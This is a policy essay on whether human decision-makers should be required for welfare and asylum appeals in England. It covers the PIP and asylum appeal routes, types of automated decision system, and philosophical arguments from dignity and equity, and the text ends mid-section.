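# Should appeals over welfare and asylum be decided by people rather than machines?

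## What is an administrative appeal, and what would it mean to reserve it for a human?

An administrative appeal is a challenge to a decision that a public authority has made about one person, such as a refusal of asylum or a disability benefit, or a parking penalty. Sometimes the authority reconsiders the decision itself, which lawyers call an internal review. In other cases the challenge goes to a tribunal, an independent body that decides such appeals, usually less formally than a court. The higher courts sit above the tribunals and deal mostly with questions of law.

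Software now calculates benefits, scores families for risk and summarises case files for judges. A large language model, an AI system trained on text, can read a whole case file and write a reasoned decision. One response is to let machines handle high-volume, low-stakes appeals, such as those over traffic tickets, and keep appeals over welfare and asylum for people. The effect would depend on what happens in these appeals now and on how much of the decision a machine would take over.

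### Two refusals, from first decision to court

Suppose two people in England each receive a letter refusing their claim. One has multiple sclerosis and claimed Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit worth over £9,000 a year at its top rates. The other claimed asylum and says the police in his own country tortured him.

An official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made the benefit decision, usually from the claim form and a report by a health professional who had questioned the claimant. A diagnosis alone is not usually enough to qualify. *Boost your knowledge, confidence and skills to challenge an unfair PIP decision*, from the legal information site Advicenow, explains that entitlement depends on how the condition affects the person and what help she needs with very specific things. Before going to a tribunal, she must usually ask for a "mandatory reconsideration",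 an internal review in which the DWP looks at the decision again, on the papers and perhaps after a phone call. According to CPAG, a charity that advises on benefits, a revised decision usually takes effect from the date of the original one, so a claimant who wins at this stage is usually paid for the time she spent waiting.

If the DWP stands by its refusal, she has a month to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, free of charge. CPAG notes that for most health-related benefits the panel consists of a judge and a doctor, sometimes with a third member who has experience of disability. None of them works for the DWP. They decide the claim afresh rather than only checking whether the official was reasonable. But they judge her condition as it was when the DWP made its decision, so if she has got worse since then, she may have to make a new claim.

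She can also expect to meet the people who decide her case at the tribunal. A claimant quoted by Muscular Dystrophy UK described a hearing with a judge, a doctor and a member concerned with daily living. The DWP's representative asked one question, the claimant talked about living with the condition, and the panel took five or ten minutes to decide in the claimant's favour. Nearly half of all hearings now happen by phone or video, according to Advicenow. It also reports that people who attend in person are slightly more likely to win, and that only 1% of successful appeals depend on new evidence. If the 1% figure is right, panels that overturn the DWP's decisions mostly do so because they read the same papers differently or believe what the claimant tells them.

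After that, she can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, and from there to the Court of Appeal, only with permission and only by arguing that the previous decision was wrong in law.

The asylum claim starts with a Home Office caseworker, who interviews the man at length and compares his account with reports on his country. There are rarely witnesses and often few documents, so the decision depends heavily on whether the caseworker believes him. If the caseworker refuses the claim, the man can appeal directly to the Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, with no compulsory internal review first. Immigration law does have an "administrative review", but the Immigration Advice Service, a commercial adviser, explains that this is for people with no right of appeal. At the tribunal, a judge reviews the evidence and makes what the charity Right to Remain calls "a new decision", based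 on whether the man would be in danger if Britain returned him now.

Rule 25 of *The Tribunal Procedure (First-tier Tribunal) (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) Rules 2014* requires the tribunal to hold a hearing before it disposes of a case, with exceptions such as when neither side objects to going without one. Guidance that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) issued in June allows the hearing to be remote and leaves that choice to a judge.

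*The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)* (Bell, 2026) lists that judge's legal duties, which are to give the issues "anxious scrutiny", meet the highest standards of procedural fairness, and raise obvious human rights points that the appellant has missed. The last duty matters in practice because many appellants are vulnerable or have no lawyer.

Asylum appeals beyond the First-tier Tribunal are limited in the same way. An appeal to the Upper Tribunal must be based on a legal mistake. The government's guide, *Appeal a decision by the immigration and asylum tribunal*, gives examples: the tribunal misread the law, followed the wrong procedure, or lacked the evidence to support its conclusion. The appellant first asks the First-tier Tribunal for permission to appeal, and a judge usually decides that request from the documents, without a hearing, as Right to Remain notes.

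On both routes, the First-tier Tribunal is normally the only place where someone outside the authority examines the facts and listens to the person concerned. A machine deciding appeals at that stage would therefore usually make the final findings of fact, even if human judges heard any further appeals.

The *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, which the House of Commons passed and sent to the Lords in November 2026, would move asylum appeals to a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. Ministers present the Authority as the solution to a queue of more than 120,000 appellants. Most cases would go to "executive adjudicators" who, as Bell points out, need no legal background. Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, defends this by pointing to magistrates and parole board members, who make weighty decisions without law degrees. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, disagrees and argues that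 appeals involving the right to life and the ban on torture need a fully trained, independent judge. A government amendment tabled in November would also let adjudicators decide whether a hearing is necessary and would make remote hearings the default, according to Nairametrics' *UK proposes new removal notice rules for migrants who exhaust appeal rights* (2026).

That dispute is about which humans should decide, and under what conditions. A rule that a person must decide the appeal would allow an adjudicator with no legal training to read the file at home and decide without ever meeting the appellant. Anyone who also wants a judge or a hearing has to argue for those separately.

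### A contested fine

A driver who disputes a council parking ticket in England writes first to the council and then, if the council refuses, to an independent adjudicator. Speeding is a criminal offence there, so a driver who rejects the fixed penalty has the case heard in a magistrates' court rather than through an administrative appeal. Some other countries, including Germany, treat minor speeding as an administrative matter.

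The evidence in parking and speeding cases tends to be limited and standardised, such as a timestamped photograph, a record of payment or a reading from a calibrated camera. The issues are usually limited and standardised too, such as whether the car was there, whether the driver had paid or could see the sign, and who was driving. A parking penalty costs tens of pounds in most of England and more in London, and the standard fixed penalty for speeding is £100 and three points on the licence. At the top rates, the PIP claimant could lose more than that every week, possibly for years.

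The contrast is not clear-cut. Twelve points normally lead to a driving ban, so a delivery driver who already has nine can lose his job over the same speeding ticket. Some motorists also cite circumstances that a speed camera doesn't record, such as a passenger who had suddenly fallen ill.

### Three kinds of machine

People who argue about "AI" in these appeals often have different machines in mind. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes by what they allow officials and citizens to do. These classes can be grouped into three kinds that matter for appeals.

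In the oldest kind, programmers code fixed eligibility rules into software, which applies them to each applicant. Benefit platforms in the United States, such as Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN, work this way. An expert can in principle trace a refusal to the rule that produced it, although this can be too tedious to be practical when thousands of rules interact. These platforms typically failed because a rule was coded wrongly or a policy's meaning changed when it was translated into software. Even a rule that is easy to read can be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a program that declines anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, and so may reject women who took maternity leave.

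Statistical prediction differs in that the system derives its decision rule from past cases instead of following one that a person wrote. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that gives each factor a weight, and it derives the weights from old child welfare records. Auditors can inspect those weights. They would learn little from inspecting the weights of a deep neural network, so they must test it from outside by watching how its outputs change with its inputs. With either kind of model, the score reflects how earlier cases with similar features turned out.

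A large language model also learns from data, but from a huge body of general text, and an outside company usually trains it. A public office then adapts it to a task with instructions in ordinary language. The model could take in an asylum interview, country reports and a refusal letter, and produce a decision with reasons. Its answers can be fluent but wrong. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models to help business owners with local rules, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a model's written reasons may not reflect what produced its answer, but may still persuade people.

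An argument against one of these machines may not apply to another. The objection that nobody can explain the decision is serious for a neural network's risk score but weak for a short, readable benefits calculator. A language model can give plausible reasons, but they may not be the real ones. The objection that a machine ignores everything not covered by the rules applies to the calculator, but less to a language model, which will at least process whatever the claimant writes, well or badly. The objection that the state is judging a man by what other people did applies to prediction from past cases, and is hard to press against a program that applies one income limit to everybody.

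Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers on AI in public administration and found that 31% motivated their work with a different system from the one they studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than their system could support. The record of automated welfare calls for similar caution, because a scandal over badly coded rules is good evidence about such rules but only indirect evidence about a language model that drafts tribunal decisions.

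### Who decides: four arrangements

How work is divided between people and machines matters as much as the technology. At one end of the range, people decide without a machine, as when a benefits panel works from a bundle of papers.

In an AI-assisted decision, a person decides with a machine's help. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, British immigration judges are already allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to produce case outlines, timelines and lists of disputed issues, and to check a decision for omissions. They are not allowed to use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for the judgment.

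In another arrangement, the machine decides and the person affected can appeal to a human. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* discusses a hypothetical based on a real Dutch case. A restaurant owner applies for a pandemic bonus through an online platform and sees a message that she is ineligible. She is given no reasons and cannot correct the form. When she asks the responsible office, she learns that the message was the formal refusal. Her only chance of having a person look at her application is to challenge that refusal.

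An official's involvement does not necessarily mean that a human makes the decision. In Australia, human assessors collect the data for aged care, but a mandatory tool assigns each person a funding level. iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that assessors could not override the tool, even when people whose health had worsened received less support.

Finally, a machine may decide with no human appeal at all. Having no human review of any kind would be extraordinary, because courts usually keep some power to review what public authorities do. More realistically, a machine would decide the appeal, and a court could review that decision only for errors of law.

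### The proposal, stated exactly

Under the proposal, when someone challenges a refusal of welfare or asylum, a person must consider the case and decide it at every stage, from internal review upwards, regardless of what a machine could do. A machine may decide challenges over high-volume, low-stakes matters such as parking tickets. The proposal has no single author, though Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has offered a version of it.

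Reserving welfare and asylum appeals for a human rules out a final decision by machine. It also rules out letting a machine decide the tribunal appeal subject to a further appeal to human judges, since those judges would seldom reopen the facts. A looser version might exempt internal review because claimants could still go to a tribunal. This would disadvantage claimants who give up after the second refusal, because if a machine had also made the first decision, no person would ever have looked at their case.

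Reserving appeals for people would still leave room for automation. The DWP could automate every first decision on PIP and still comply, provided that people decided any challenges. A judge could use a machine's summary, or even its draft, as long as she really considered the case and made the decision herself. The proposal's wording does not specify how much help from a machine would be too much.

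Dividing appeals by their stakes also differs from some existing law. Conticelli reports that Catalonia and Andalusia allow full automation only for decisions that involve no discretion, meaning the law leaves no room to choose between outcomes or weigh circumstances that the rules do not list. Under that test, a machine could apply a strict income limit to a destitute family, but a human would have to decide a motorist's plea for leniency. If appeals are divided by stakes, a person decides the family's appeal and a machine may decide the motorist's.

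## What does the dignity argument claim, and does it hold?

Anyone who wants people to decide the serious appeals needs a reason that would still apply if machines became more accurate than people. Supporters of the dignity argument propose one. They hold that a state fails to respect a person when it judges their fundamental rights by machine, whatever the result. An article in Village Magazine, an Irish periodical, says "Even if the machine were right, it would be wrong" about cases of liberty and child custody.

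To turn that intuition into an argument takes three premises and a conclusion:

1. When the state decides about a person's fundamental rights, it must treat her as someone to whom it owes reasons.
2. Only a being that can understand those reasons, and answer for its judgment, can treat her that way.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. So when a machine decides, the state wrongs her, even if the decision is correct.

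The list combines several writers' arguments, because each writer who appeals to dignity supplies only some of the steps. Owing someone reasons means that the state must take in the reasons she offers, such as why she missed an assessment, and tell her why it refused. Answering for a judgment means explaining it when someone challenges it and accepting the blame if it was careless.

### Four versions

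Immanuel Kant thought that people have an inner worth beyond any price, because they can govern themselves by moral principles that apply to everyone. Stahl (2023), in *Dignity*, quotes the rule that follows from this, that we must always treat other people as ends and "not merely as a means". A state uses people as means whenever it taxes them, but it breaks Kant's rule only if it treats them merely as means.

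German constitutional law has a similar principle, the "object formula", under which the state may not reduce a person to a mere object for someone else's goals. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, apply it to automated decisions. They point out that most machine learning sorts a person into categories built from data about other people and ignores what is particular to that person. They add that Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions, and that its original purpose was also to protect people from being treated as mere objects. This version of the argument applies much better to statistical prediction than to a benefits calculator or a language model.

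Other writers locate the respect in the procedure. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, distinguished adjudication by the way the affected person takes part, which is by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, added the psychological claim that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that "the loss of the opportunity to do so denies our self-worth". Aziz Huq quotes this passage in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) in order to dispute it.

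Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, connects dignity to rank. The word once described the standing of a noble, and Waldron argues that the modern idea extends to everyone the respect that nobles received. In a courtroom, this means officials have to pay attention to a person's point of view. They may not just decide among themselves what to do about him, as they would with a dangerous dog.

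A version of the argument from computer science starts with the people a rule does not fit. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, observe that a rule that works well on average can still be wrong for a particular person, and that nobody can list the exceptions in advance, since anyone who could would correct the rule. So a decision-maker should not presume that an accurate rule suits the claimant before her. She should first take care to exclude the possibility that he is an exception, with more care the more harm a mistake would do. When the risk is high, she should start by presuming that he is one.

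Cen and Raghavan model the right on *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court refused to let a state make the death penalty mandatory because a court had to consider the individual's record and circumstances first. The right does not entitle anyone to a favourable decision. Cen and Raghavan link it to "recognition dignity", the idea that respect for people includes respect for what makes each of them different.

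The fourth version concerns who the judge is. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who make decisions in a democracy should themselves be liable to decisions of the same kind, a condition they call "role-reversibility". A juror who convicts a defendant, for example, knows that he or she could one day be tried too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson add, only half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They think role-reversibility makes a judgment part of a community's self-rule.

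### "Death by algorithm"

A similar debate about dignity has arisen over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, opposed using them without meaningful human control even if they came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. His argument has the same form as the claim that a machine's decision wrongs an appellant even when it is correct.

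Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out Heyns's reasons. He thought that "death by algorithm", as he called it, treats people like pests and makes the target an object to destroy, with no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity. He also thought that the people in whose name the weapon kills lose some of their own dignity, because they give up the opportunity to make a moral decision.

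Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, replied on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) by asking what is special about these weapons. If dignity rests on our ability to make our own choices, a missile fired by a human violates dignity just as much, because it destroys that ability just as thoroughly. If the offence lies instead in being killed by something of lower rank, a person who dies of a bacterial infection has also suffered a violation of dignity, which Pop finds hard to believe.

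According to Sharkey, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons could cause civilians such dread that it violates their dignity, but says that drones and remote-controlled missiles can do that too. Sharkey sees many strong reasons to ban autonomous weapons, but she concludes that the harm to dignity is not unique to them and advises campaigners not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

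These replies are weaker against the case for human judges. A soldier under fire gets no hearing whether a person or a machine is shooting, but a benefits appellant normally gets a hearing and then reasons for the decision. Replacing her panel with a machine therefore takes away something she had. Pop's example of the bacterium doesn't apply here either, because the state, unlike a bacterium, owes people an explanation. The appellant's complaint is against the state, for handing her case to something that cannot explain its decision.

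How much an appellant loses when a machine decides the appeal depends on the kind of human decision-making it replaces. If the alternative is one of Britain's proposed executive adjudicators skimming an asylum file at home, Pop's question about what makes the machine special is much harder to answer.

### Is "dignity" too vague to decide anything?

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, declines to base the case for human decisions on "dignity", partly because the word has so many meanings. He cites a 2011 survey that found five in US Supreme Court opinions alone. Stahl recounts that Canada's Supreme Court stopped using dignity as a test in discrimination cases because the concept was confusing, hard to apply and an extra burden on the people bringing claims.

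Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, note that the EU's AI Act uses the word "dignity" six times without defining it, and that writers have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for old people. They also argue that if human dignity is inviolable, as Kant and the German constitution hold, then no machine can take it away. A critic can mean at most that someone treated a person as if she had no dignity, and must then explain what that treatment consisted of. They suspect that "dignity" often stands in for a more concrete value, such as equality or autonomy, and would prefer people to name that value.

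The bioethicist Ruth Macklin proposed deleting the word "dignity" from an argument to see whether the argument loses anything. Stahl in effect applies this test to the case of Ibrahim Diallo, who lost his job in Los Angeles for three weeks in 2017 after an automated system dismissed him. Security staff escorted him out, and at first his own manager couldn't find out why. The system had dismissed him because a departing employee had failed to give an approval. His treatment was plainly wrong, and we can see that without a theory of dignity.

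The numbered argument passes Macklin's test because it does not use the word "dignity". Its premises are about reasons, understanding and answering for a judgment. People can disagree about these, but they are definite enough to argue over. The charge of vagueness therefore succeeds against anyone who appeals to dignity without explaining it, but not against this argument.

The object formula does worse, since "mere object" is scarcely clearer than "dignity". Orwat and colleagues, who take the formula seriously, concede that nobody has yet worked out which features would show that an automated decision violates it. They suggest that a ban might make sense when the authority cannot explain the criteria behind a decision, or when the decision concerns goods that a person needs for a decent life, which would include subsistence benefits but few parking penalties. These suggestions are sensible,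 but they depend on the need for an explanation and the importance of the goods, and asking whether the machine treated the claimant as an object adds nothing to them.

### Does the state owe her a hearing?

Huq also doubts that people have a claim to take part in a decision whether or not this affects the outcome. He looks for such a claim in American criminal trials, where it ought to be strongest. A defendant may represent himself, even if he does it badly. But most defendants speak through a lawyer, and those who speak for themselves have to follow strict formal rules. Huq concludes that the law protects a defendant's choice of representative rather than his personal involvement.

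The comparison between a lawyer and a machine judge misses the point, because only the machine replaces the person who listens. A lawyer speaks in someone's place, and even a defendant who stays silent throughout his trial still has a judge or jury who must make up their minds about him.

Huq raises a better challenge, based on legislation, in discussing due process. A legislature can cut a benefit for a million people without hearing from any of them. If the state can do that, why does it owe one claimant a hearing? When the state refuses her PIP, it makes a claim about her in particular, which it doesn't do when it cuts a benefit for everyone. It may say that she can cook a meal unaided, when she knows that she drops the pan. She should have a chance to reply to such a claim, and a state that denies her the chance treats her own account of her life as irrelevant.

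Huq acknowledges in a footnote that his position has a gap here. T.R.S. Allan, a legal theorist, argues that the law's moral claim on a citizen's allegiance depends on letting her take part as a responsible equal. Huq writes that he may have no complete response, but that he is not convinced a legitimate state must involve each person in its deliberations. Allan's argument would need some adjustment for asylum, because the man who fled torture is not a citizen and Britain does not yet have his allegiance.

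So the premise about reasons holds for decisions that depend on facts about one person. But it requires only that the state consider what she says and explain a refusal, which it could in principle do in writing.

### Who has to understand the case?

The next premise, that only a being capable of understanding can give her this respect, is open to objection. A refusal letter comes from the department, and the claimant may never learn who wrote it. If the department listens to complaints, publishes its reasons, corrects mistakes and pays compensation, it may respect her well enough even if no particular official does.

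That is convincing for some decisions. Suppose that Parliament bars anyone with savings above a certain limit from a benefit, and a program applies the rule. People debated the rule, understood the reasons for it and can answer for it at an election. When the program refuses a claimant who admits to having savings above the limit, a human official would seem to add nothing except a check that the program worked.

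Huq argues that people shape every machine's decisions to some extent, because engineers choose its data and design. He concludes that a demand for a "human decision" must be a demand for human judgment at a certain moment, after the machine has dealt with the individual, and he asks why that moment should matter so much.

Who decides an appeal matters because some questions arise only when it is heard. Parliament cannot decide in advance whether a particular man is lying about what the police did to him. If a machine decides his appeal and finds against him, the tribunal will state in its written decision that his account is not credible, although none of its members has disbelieved it. Good procedures cannot make up for that, because a tribunal can judge his story only through its members or the machine they have put in their place.

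Disbelieving someone is closer to accusing them than to measuring something, which is how the argument can answer a critic who points out that courts rely on instruments all the time. A DNA test can settle whether two people are related, and nobody thinks it demeans them. But if someone accuses me of lying, I can expect him to defend the charge and to withdraw it if he can't. When a state uses a machine to make the accusation, nobody holds the view that the accused person wants to change.

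This defence creates a problem for the proposal to divide appeals by their stakes. It supports a human decision wherever the outcome depends on judging a person, even when the stakes are low, as with a motorist who swears that his passenger had fallen ill. It gives little support for a human decision in a very serious case that a clear rule settles. The premise refers to fundamental rights, which excludes the motorist, but that limit is only stipulated and needs a separate justification.

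### What a machine cannot do

Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, defends the premise that a machine cannot judge. Even if an AI system accurately predicted how a good human judge would decide each case, its predictions would still come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. He argues that a valid judicial decision has to rest on the right sort of rationale, and that a correlation is not one, however often the two lead to the same result.

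That is a claim about what AI systems are, and it could be false of later ones. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have dignity. Rueda and colleagues cite J.S. Gordon, who argues that an AI with certain properties could have even the dignity that Kant ascribed to rational beings. If Gordon is right, the dignity argument would rule out today's machines as judges but not a machine with those properties, and its supporters could accept that.

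The other half of the premise, about answering for a judgment, depends less on how capable machines become. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues warned that the explanation may not reflect what led to the result. It also makes no sense to blame the model for carelessness. Huq would reply that judges are opaque too, and that an untrained defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as any algorithm. He is right that a judge's stated reasons can be a rationalisation. But a judge can answer for a decision even if her mind is opaque, because giving false reasons is wrong and other people can hold her to the reasons she gave.

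### Could the judge stand in the dock?

Role-reversibility is another argument for excluding machines, and it doesn't depend on what they can understand. It works well for disability benefits, because the judge who hears the PIP claimant's appeal could develop multiple sclerosis and need the same benefit.

The reversibility argument works badly for asylum, because a judge who is a British citizen will not be seeking asylum in Britain. Supporters could argue more loosely that she might have been born in the appellant's country and fled its police, which could be true of any human judge but not of a machine. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value reversibility as a form of democratic equality among people who govern themselves. The asylum seeker usually has no vote and had no part in making the law that the judge applies to him, so the looser argument rests more on fellow feeling than on self-government.

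Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, challenges the idea as an objection to AI judges. He accepts that human judges must be liable to face decisions like those they make. But he argues that this is a formal requirement that serves other ends, which a machine might achieve in another way. One such end might be to deter judges from a harshness they would hate to suffer themselves. If so, designers who could test a machine for harshness and correct it would not need to make it vulnerable to such decisions.

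Henderson and Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject after the arrival of generative AI. Their 2023 paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argues that reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. Huq had already pointed out that it is difficult to rest a right on mercy, because nobody is entitled to mercy. This objection is stronger in these appeals than in a criminal court, because a refugee who asks for protection, or a disabled woman who meets the conditions for PIP, is claiming what the law already gives them. Role-reversibility remains a good argument for juries, but it does little to show that a person must decide an asylum appeal.

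### Officials who treat people as files

Huq's most forceful objection is that supporters of human decisions assume, rather than prove, that a human decision-maker respects people more than a machine does. In systems that handle huge numbers of cases, such as welfare, an official may rank the claimant in a hurry, dislike her on sight or be prejudiced against people like her. She has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, perhaps in public. Huq suggests that a machine, which doesn't judge anyone's character, might often protect her dignity better.

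PIP shows how this could be true. The assessment covers whether a claimant can wash and use the toilet without help, and some people would much rather type the answers into a form than say them aloud to a panel. Others would want the panel to look at them while they explained. Huq offers his point as a plausible assumption rather than a finding, and surveys would be needed to find out what claimants prefer.

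Orwat and colleagues concede that human officials also turn people into numbers, but they argue that a fully automated process differs because it usually considers no further information about the person and her situation. That was a fair description of scoring systems in 2022, but a language model can take in a long letter describing both.

A better reply is that officials who violate the standard don't show that it is wrong. A claimant humiliated by an assessor can complain that he could have listened and didn't. Everyone understands that complaint, and a tribunal or a manager can act on it. When a machine decides, indifference to the claimant is how the system works rather than a lapse by someone who knew better.

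The reply defends the standard but weakens the case for the proposal. A rule that a person must decide guarantees only that the decision-maker is capable of respect. An adjudicator with twelve minutes for each file may give the appellant no more consideration than a machine would, and both decisions would then be objectionable under the dignity argument. Anyone who makes that argument must therefore also ask for time, training and usually a hearing.

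Huq also suggests that the wish for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference. What strikes us as dehumanising may seem ordinary to our children. This is a serious problem for Mashaw's version, which depends on a felt loss of self-worth and would have nothing left to protect if people stopped feeling it. But the claim that somebody should answer for calling a man a liar does not depend on how he feels about machines. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which is attractive only if machines are good enough at the task.

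### Waiting injures dignity too

An asylum appellant in Britain may wait a long time, unable to plan his life and usually without permission to work. If his claim is good, every month of waiting is a wrong to him. The same is true of every month a claimant goes without Personal Independence Payment (PIP) because an official misjudged her.

Even a strict account of dignity can cover these injuries. Birnbacher's short list of the rights that dignity implies, which Sharkey reproduces, includes support in severe need, a minimum quality of life and a minimum of freedom. None of the listed rights concerns who must make a decision. By Birnbacher's standard, a machine that correctly and promptly paid a destitute claimant would serve her dignity better than a courteous tribunal that reached her case two years later.

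Some defenders would say that dignity sets an absolute limit, which the state may not cross for the sake of speed, but this does not help when dignity is at stake on both sides. Their better answer is that the state itself creates most of the delay. It decides how many judges to appoint and how carefully its officials make the first decision, so it can hardly use the queue as a reason to stop listening to people. This is a fair criticism of governments, but if the government does not intend to hire anyone, the choice for someone in the queue may still be between a machine now and a person much later.

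### What the surviving versions support

The claim to be heard and the claim to be an exception both withstand these objections, although they lead to different rules. Cen and Raghavan argue for a right to a careful decision and do not object to machines as such. A machine could partly satisfy that right by estimating its uncertainty and passing doubtful cases to a person, but it would miss people who are unusual in ways its data doesn't record. That is a strong reason to let claimants explain themselves in their own words and to have a person check high-risk refusals, but it would weaken as machines got better at spotting such cases.

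The claim to be heard gives firmer support to a human judge, because it concerns who forms and defends the judgment, but it does not support the whole proposal. Suppose a machine accepts an appellant's account and he receives asylum within a week. According to the numbered argument, the state has wronged him because a machine decided about his fundamental rights. He would probably disagree, since the state has not accused him of anything or refused him anything, and he needs no one to defend the judgment. The conclusion is much more plausible if it covers only refusals. A machine could then allow strong appeals and send the rest to a judge, which the proposal currently forbids.

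Another question is whether an appellant could choose to have a machine decide. A report for the Böll Foundation, which Sharkey discusses in the context of weapons, distinguishes a dignity argument based on the victim's right from one based on the duty of the person who acts to exercise human judgment before taking a life, whatever the victim might want. People can usually waive their own rights, but they cannot release others from that kind of duty.

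In appeals, the claim to be heard seems to be the appellant's right. It exists for her benefit, and in some cases she can already agree to a decision without a hearing. A Kantian might object that nobody can consent to being treated as a thing, but asking a machine to decide a benefits claim is very different from selling oneself into slavery. To deny her that choice, a supporter of the proposal would need to show that the state has a duty to have people decide appeals even when the appellant would prefer a machine. Heyns argued for such a duty in decisions to kill, where the people who delegate the decision have a moral responsibility of their own. That duty is harder to establish when an appellant wants her PIP claim decided this week and would be free to ask for a judge if the machine turned her down.

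## What other ethical reasons favour a human decision-maker?

In some appeals nobody doubts the appellant's word, so the argument that someone should answer for disbelieving her hardly applies. Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis goes into hospital with a severe relapse the day before a letter arrives confirming that the DWP won't pay her PIP. She comes home nine days before the one-month deadline for appealing, but she can barely hold a pen or read a page, and the letter stays in a pile with her other post. Her appeal reaches the tribunal two weeks late, with a discharge letter from the hospital.

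The tribunal can admit a late appeal, but normally not one more than a year late. Everyone accepts that she was ill. No rule determines whether nine days at home should have been enough, so the judge has to decide.

Equity, freedom from arbitrary power, fairness between people with competing complaints, and care are all reasons for a person to decide these appeals. The sort of person needed depends on the reason, and some of the reasons are compatible with a machine doing more than the proposal allows.

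### When a good rule gives a bad result

Laws have to be general, so they sometimes give the wrong result in a case that their makers did not foresee. Aristotle held in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that the right course is then to decide as the legislator would have if he had known about the case. He called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

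A one-month deadline is a good rule because it lets the DWP close its files and most people can meet it. But it gives a bad result for someone who was too ill to read her post. A programmer could add an exception for anyone who is in hospital on the day of the deadline, but she was home by then. Allowing a week's grace after discharge wouldn't help her either. Each exception is another general rule that will suit some cases badly.

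The same reasoning applies to asylum. An appellant who first mentions something serious at the tribunal may have made it up after the refusal, so judges have reason to be wary. But he may also have been too ashamed to tell the first interviewer about it, for example if the police raped him.

Equity is different from mercy. The hospital claimant is asking for what the people who set the deadline would probably have given her, whereas someone who forgot to appeal would be asking for mercy. The objection that nobody has a right to mercy therefore doesn't apply to her claim. Mercy also doesn't always require a judge with wide discretion. Tasioulas (2024) points out in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that legal rules can provide for it, as sentencing guidelines do when they treat an offender's repentance as a reason for leniency.

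Kant, whom Tasioulas quotes, called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard". A more recent objection is that a power to make exceptions seems likely to produce what Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony call "noise", meaning unwanted variation between judgments. One judge might admit a late appeal while another refuses one just like it. Tasioulas replies that exceptions are noisy only if there is no good reason for them, or if judges fail to recognise the reason when there is one. This defends the principle of allowing exceptions, but leaves open how often judges recognise good reasons for them.

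People other than judges can also act equitably. Aristotle's equitable person "is no stickler for his rights" and tends to take less than the law allows him. The DWP could act that way here by not objecting to a late appeal, which would then normally go ahead.

These objections apply most strongly to a machine that can only follow rules written in advance. In a 2019 lecture Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, spoke of a widespread perception of AI as "fixed and remorseless, an infernal machine". A language model isn't fixed in that way, so the need for equity no longer rules out every machine. Given the discharge letter, a language model could produce a decision that nine days were too few because a relapse may affect a person's eyesight and hands, even though nobody had programmed an exception.

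Doubt remains because a machine can reach a good result for a bad reason. Tasioulas gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. A language model might likewise admit the appeal because the claimant writes well, not because she was ill. But testers can check for this by running the same file without the discharge letter, or with the same facts in clumsier English, and seeing whether the result changes. They cannot test a judge this way on the same case, because the judge would remember having already decided it.

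A harder problem arises where the law leaves a choice open. Vos (2025) says in *Keynote Speech* that experiments in some countries have shown that machines can give equally compelling reasons for and against in a range of cases. Barristers can also argue either side, but we don't let them decide the case. If a model can defend either answer to the question about the nine days, the claimant has little assurance that it weighed the reasons it gives.

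If one model decides every late appeal, the way it treats nine days at home also becomes, in practice, a general rule that nobody has published. Equity is therefore an excellent reason not to let a program enforce the deadline by itself, but if a well-tested language model makes the decisions, it is a reason for caution and for having a person review the refusals.

### Depending on someone's goodwill

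The philosopher Philip Pettit builds an account of freedom on the case of a slave whose master never interferes with him but could start at any time. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes freedom as a legally secured independence from the wishes of others, which a slave lacks however much latitude his master gives him. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* quotes Pettit's 1997 definition, on which one agent dominates another by having "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis". Power is arbitrary in this sense when its holder need not justify using it or consider the interests of those it affects.

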